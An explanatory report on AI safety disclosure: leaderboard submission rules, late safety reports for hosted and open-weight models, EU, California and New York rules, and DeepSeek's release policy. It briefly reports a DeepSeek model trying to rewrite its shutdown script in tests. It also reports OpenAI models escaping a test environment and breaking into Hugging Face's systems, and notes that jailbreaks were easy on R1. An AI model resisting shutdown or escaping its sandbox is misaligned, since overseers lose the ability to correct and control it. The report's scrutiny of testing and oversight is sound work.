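To enter a reward model on RewardBench, a developer posts the model's Hugging Face name on the benchmark's GitHub page. If the model has an unusual design, the developer also contributes the code to run it. The developer doesn't have to provide a paper or a statement about the training data. RewardBench 2, which shares the same code repository, doesn't require a paper either. When the maintainers flagged models for contamination, they kept them in the ranking with a warning sign next to their names.

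Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of general language models that closed in 2025, was stricter. Its submission program rejected any model that had no licence or no model card, or whose card had fewer than 200 characters of text. Hugging Face therefore required more from developers who wanted their models ranked than from those who only wanted to upload them. Two hundred characters is about 30 words, so a developer could pass without naming any dataset. But the check was automatic and ran before a model was scored, and the same program could have checked for the starting model and the source of the preference data. Users could also report suspected contamination, and visitors could hide models the maintainers had flagged.

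A leaderboard that demanded much more would lose entries. Developers can run RewardBench themselves and publish the score in their own announcement, where nobody will add a warning. The ranking would also be less useful if the strongest models were missing. The maintainers could avoid both problems by ranking every model immediately and printing "training data not described" beside the score until the developer supplies a description. The satellite-imagery survey proposes a similar label for tables of results, to show which scores the researchers measured themselves and which they copied from other papers.

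## When must safety reports for the most capable models appear, and do developers comply?

Conference and leaderboard organizers mainly ask how a developer built a model and how well it scores. For the most capable models, outsiders also want to know which dangers the developer tested for, and governments have begun to set deadlines for disclosing this information.

The delays with the best-documented dates involve hosted models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Google, OpenAI and xAI had publicly promised to report on their models' risks, and journalists noticed when the reports didn't appear. These cases show how promptly large companies publish when they have money, staff and a promise to keep. They are weaker evidence of how much harm a delay can do with open weights, because a company that hosts its model can still change it after release.

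xAI did this with Grok 4 in July 2025. When users asked the model for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. If people had downloaded the weights, each of them would have had to find out about the problem and fix it separately.

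### Three late reports in 2025

A hosted model has no public weights, so the delay here runs from the day people outside the company could first use it.

| Model | First public use | Promise | First safety report | Delay | Fuller report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February | White House pledge, 2023 | 25 February | 23 days | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | Report "forthcoming", 2 April | Mid-April | About 3 weeks | Late June |
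| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | Seoul pledge, 2024 | 20 August | 42 days | – |

OpenAI first offered Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to subscribers paying $200 a month. It published the tool's system card when it extended access to cheaper plans.

Google took about as long with Gemini 2.5 Pro but attracted far more criticism. It had advertised the model as ahead of its rivals "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was coming. A week later Google still had not published it, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

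The model card that followed was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and pointed out that it lacked important results, such as whether testers could trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. Bankston gave two possible explanations, though nobody outside Google could tell which was true. Google might not have finished testing, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until every user had the model (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

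Google also argued that the early version didn't need a card yet, telling TechCrunch that it was an "experimental" release meant to gather feedback before the real launch. But Google was also making the model widely available to American college students.

The longer report came in late June, months after the full version's release according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. But Google had promised the report for the final version, which it declared generally available on 17 June. The report was therefore about on time by Google's definition of a release, though three months late by the ordinary definition.

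A developer of open weights can't make much use of this defence, because it can't limit what people do with a preview once they have the files.

xAI published no safety report when it launched Grok 4 and didn't answer when asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested for dangerous capabilities. Samuel Marks, a researcher at rival Anthropic, replied that outsiders couldn't know which tests xAI had run or whether it had run them properly. xAI eventually published a model card, dated 20 August.

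### Did the companies break their promises?

Critics of Google cited three commitments it had made. At the White House in July 2023, Google, OpenAI and others pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial testing. In October 2023, Google also accepted a G7 code that calls for public reporting of a system's capabilities and limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, xAI and other companies promised to be open about how they assess risks, except where this would increase the risks or reveal sensitive commercial information.

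None of these pledges set a deadline, so Google could call any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate", and xAI could publish six weeks late without missing a formal deadline. The critics' reading of the White House pledge is still better, because a report on whether a model is fit to release is most useful before people start relying on the model. A pledge that companies could satisfy at any time would also mean very little.

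In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called Google's delay "a troubling breach of trust". The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they had done their work. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that testers, including UK AISI, had examined Gemini 2.5. This was more than Google had been willing to say in April, but it didn't make clear when the company would publish next time.

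A developer can also skip the safety report by deciding that its model isn't advanced enough to need one. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, which had a safety report, but OpenAI's newer reasoning models scored higher than it on many tests.

### What came with the open weights

Open-weight developers have varied much more. The table lists the safety results that were available around the time people could first download each model.

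| Model | With the weights | Later |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Methods paper without a safety evaluation | Safety evaluation in *Nature*, 240 days after release |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Short model card that describes tests but gives few results | No paper after five months |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Model card and a study of deliberate misuse | – |
| Gemma 4, April 2026 | Model card reporting "minimal policy violations" | Technical report in July |
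| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | No scores for cyber capability, agent security or safeguards | CAISI's assessment after 31 days |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Preliminary government cyber tests, published four days earlier | Further government testing planned |

DeepSeek-R1 shows why methods papers and safety reports need separate dates. DeepSeek published the methods paper promptly, but its first published safety evaluation appeared in *Nature*, according to Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models*. The evaluation found that jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety training, was particularly easy with R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

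OpenAI did much better with gpt-oss. Before releasing the weights, its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They judged that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for "High" risk, and published the study on the day of release. This is the right test for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can do the same. Outsiders still had to accept OpenAI's threshold, but they could see the reasoning before deciding whether to use the model.

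Meta's model card for Llama 4 covers chemical and biological weapons, child safety and cyberattacks. It describes how Meta tested for these dangers and what Meta concluded, but gives very little information about how the model performed. Kahn and Nolan compare its length and detail with those of the card Google was criticised for.

Z.ai did better with GLM-5.3 later that summer, when it published some hacking scores before the weights.

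The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded the companies more broadly in its Summer 2025 AI Safety Index. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, got the highest grade, a C+. Meta got a D, and DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) each got an F. These grades cover whole companies, including management and long-term plans, so an F doesn't mean that a particular model had no safety tests. The index came out before gpt-oss and doesn't measure how soon a report follows a release.

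Chinese companies may also test more than they publish. DIGITIMES, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that DeepSeek had evaluated its systems for frontier risks but had not disclosed what it tested or when. Experts said companies disclose little because Beijing is watchful about AI risks and because they fear damaging confidence in their products.

### The laws that set a date

| Rule | Models covered | What the developer must provide | Deadline |
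|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | Public summary of training content | When the model goes on the EU market |
| EU Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk, if the developer has signed | Safety report to the AI Office | The same day, or up to 15 business days later |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Public transparency report | On or before deployment |
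| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | The same, from January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of what it used for training. Under the European Commission's template, the summary is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, and the Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public hub as putting it on the market. The provider must also prepare technical documentation, including test results, and give it to regulators on request and to companies building on the model, but doesn't have to publish it.

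The Act exempts free and open-source models from the technical documentation requirement unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A model counts as open source only if its licence is permissive enough. DeepSeek's usual MIT licence qualifies, but Meta's Llama licence doesn't, because it limits the number of users in a way the Commission's guidelines don't accept.

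The compute threshold can miss important models. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training data. DeepSeek-R1 started from a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

R1's training compute was about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's, although the model was among the best open-weight models in the world when it came out. The Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to take the initiative.

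The Code of Practice is more exact for models with systemic risk. It is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office accepts that they are acting in good faith, they can take up to 15 more business days, provided they immediately submit an interim report explaining why they are going ahead with the release.

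This limit applies to a confidential report to the AI Office. The Code requires a public summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and it sets no date for the summary, so a company can meet every European deadline while its users still wait for the safety results. If the limit had applied to public reports in 2025, OpenAI would have missed the 21 February deadline for Deep Research by four days, Google the 15 April deadline for Gemini 2.5 Pro by a day or two, and xAI the 30 July deadline for Grok 4 by three weeks.

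California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is stricter about publication. A developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with", deploying it, and deployment includes letting other people copy or modify the model. All frontier developers must state basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A smaller company with a frontier model could therefore publish its report on time without disclosing any safety test results. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

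Lawmakers amended New York's RAISE Act so that its definitions closely follow California's. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer can have broken its publication rule yet.

A deadline for the report doesn't guarantee enough time for the tests. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, uses an AI model and spot checks to compile public information on how long outside evaluators had before a launch. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. Under the EU's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and among these cases only METR's access to GPT-5 came close to that.

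### Is a small reward model covered?

A typical reward model is almost certainly not a general-purpose model under the AI Act. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, a general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and be able to do many different tasks well. The Commission's guidelines use two indicators: more than 10²³ operations in training, and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. A typical reward model with eight billion parameters may meet the first if it comes from a model like Llama 3 8B, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, but it fails the second because it only produces a score.

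A reward model that writes out its judgements, such as DeepSeek-GRM, comes closer to being covered by the Act. But someone who adapts another company's model normally becomes responsible for it under the Act only if the further training takes more than a third of the original compute. Training an eight-billion-parameter reward model on 80,000 preference pairs, with 1,000 tokens per response, would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 1/30,000 of that threshold.

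California and New York use the same threshold, which is higher still. Even counting the compute from Llama 3 8B's original training, the reward model would fall short of it by a factor of about 140.

So a team that uploaded a new reward model like Starling today with a blank model card would break none of these rules. The reward model might still appear in the technical documentation for a larger model, because the AI Act requires that documentation to describe the training process. Regulators could then learn which reward model a company had used, but the documentation would not inform other users of that reward model.

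### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek will compare each new model with existing ones separately in each area, because a model with average scores overall could still be the most dangerous in one area.

| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
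|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with that model or above it, but below the frontier | Further analysis, safeguards, testing without guardrails, and committee approval |
| L3 | At the frontier or beyond it | A documented safety margin below the company's red lines, and committee approval |

Approval for the hosted service no longer carries over to the weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the filters on DeepSeek's web service are not included in the download. In tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time with the filters on and 40% of the time without them. DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia to assess V4-Pro-0813, and the report came out on 25 November. If the number in the model's name is its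 release date, 13 August, the report came out 104 days after the model.

Testing without filters is a clear improvement, but it is a less demanding test than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. It shows how the model behaves as downloaded, but not what someone could make it do with further training.

A model's tier also depends on what other companies have released. If another company releases a more dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek's next model may drop from L2 to L1 without being any safer. This is partly reasonable, because a model adds less risk when people can already download a more dangerous one. But if several companies had the same policy, each could release riskier models because the others had. DeepSeek says it will record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which would help if it gives the cumulative figure real weight.

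DeepSeek will publish a model card at the same time as the weights, and a technical report "where applicable", according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. It doesn't promise to publish safety results any earlier. The card must name the risk areas DeepSeek assessed, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, give the reasons for the release, and describe the training data. That is far more than DeepSeek supplied with R1, and if the company keeps to it, users will have at least a summary on the day of release.

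The most important document, the full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin, will probably stay private. DeepSeek has to record the margin internally, but ChinaTechNews notes that it hasn't committed to publishing the full analysis. Outsiders won't be able to work out the margin because the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members from management and teams including product and operations, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). It may invite outside experts but doesn't have to.

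No law obliges DeepSeek to keep the policy. The Chinese government could stop companies from releasing weights, but Tech Policy Press infers from the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials didn't consider the risk unacceptable. The policy won't be seriously tested until a DeepSeek model reaches L3.

### Alleged breaches and official responses

The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns a company's safeguards rather than a late report. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classified the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's safety framework required protections against misaligned behaviour for such a model, but the company hadn't put them in place, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published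 frameworks. OpenAI said that its framework was ambiguously worded, that the protections weren't required in this case, and that it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The group could make this accusation because OpenAI had published a system card with the model. Without the card, the group could more easily have faulted OpenAI for not publishing one, but it would have known much less about what OpenAI had done.

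In the EU, the duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began, including the original releases of Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order changes. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and to use these powers when discussions aren't enough.

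The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By then it had a more urgent problem than late documentation, because OpenAI had confirmed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

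On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called the affair the first test of the rules. The Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

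No regulator appears to have penalised a developer for publishing a safety report late. The EU AI Office may not have the staff to chase every missing document. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Companies that build on a general-purpose model could help the Commission, which has opened a channel for their complaints about the model's documentation. But if the open-source exemption covers the model, they would have few grounds for complaint.
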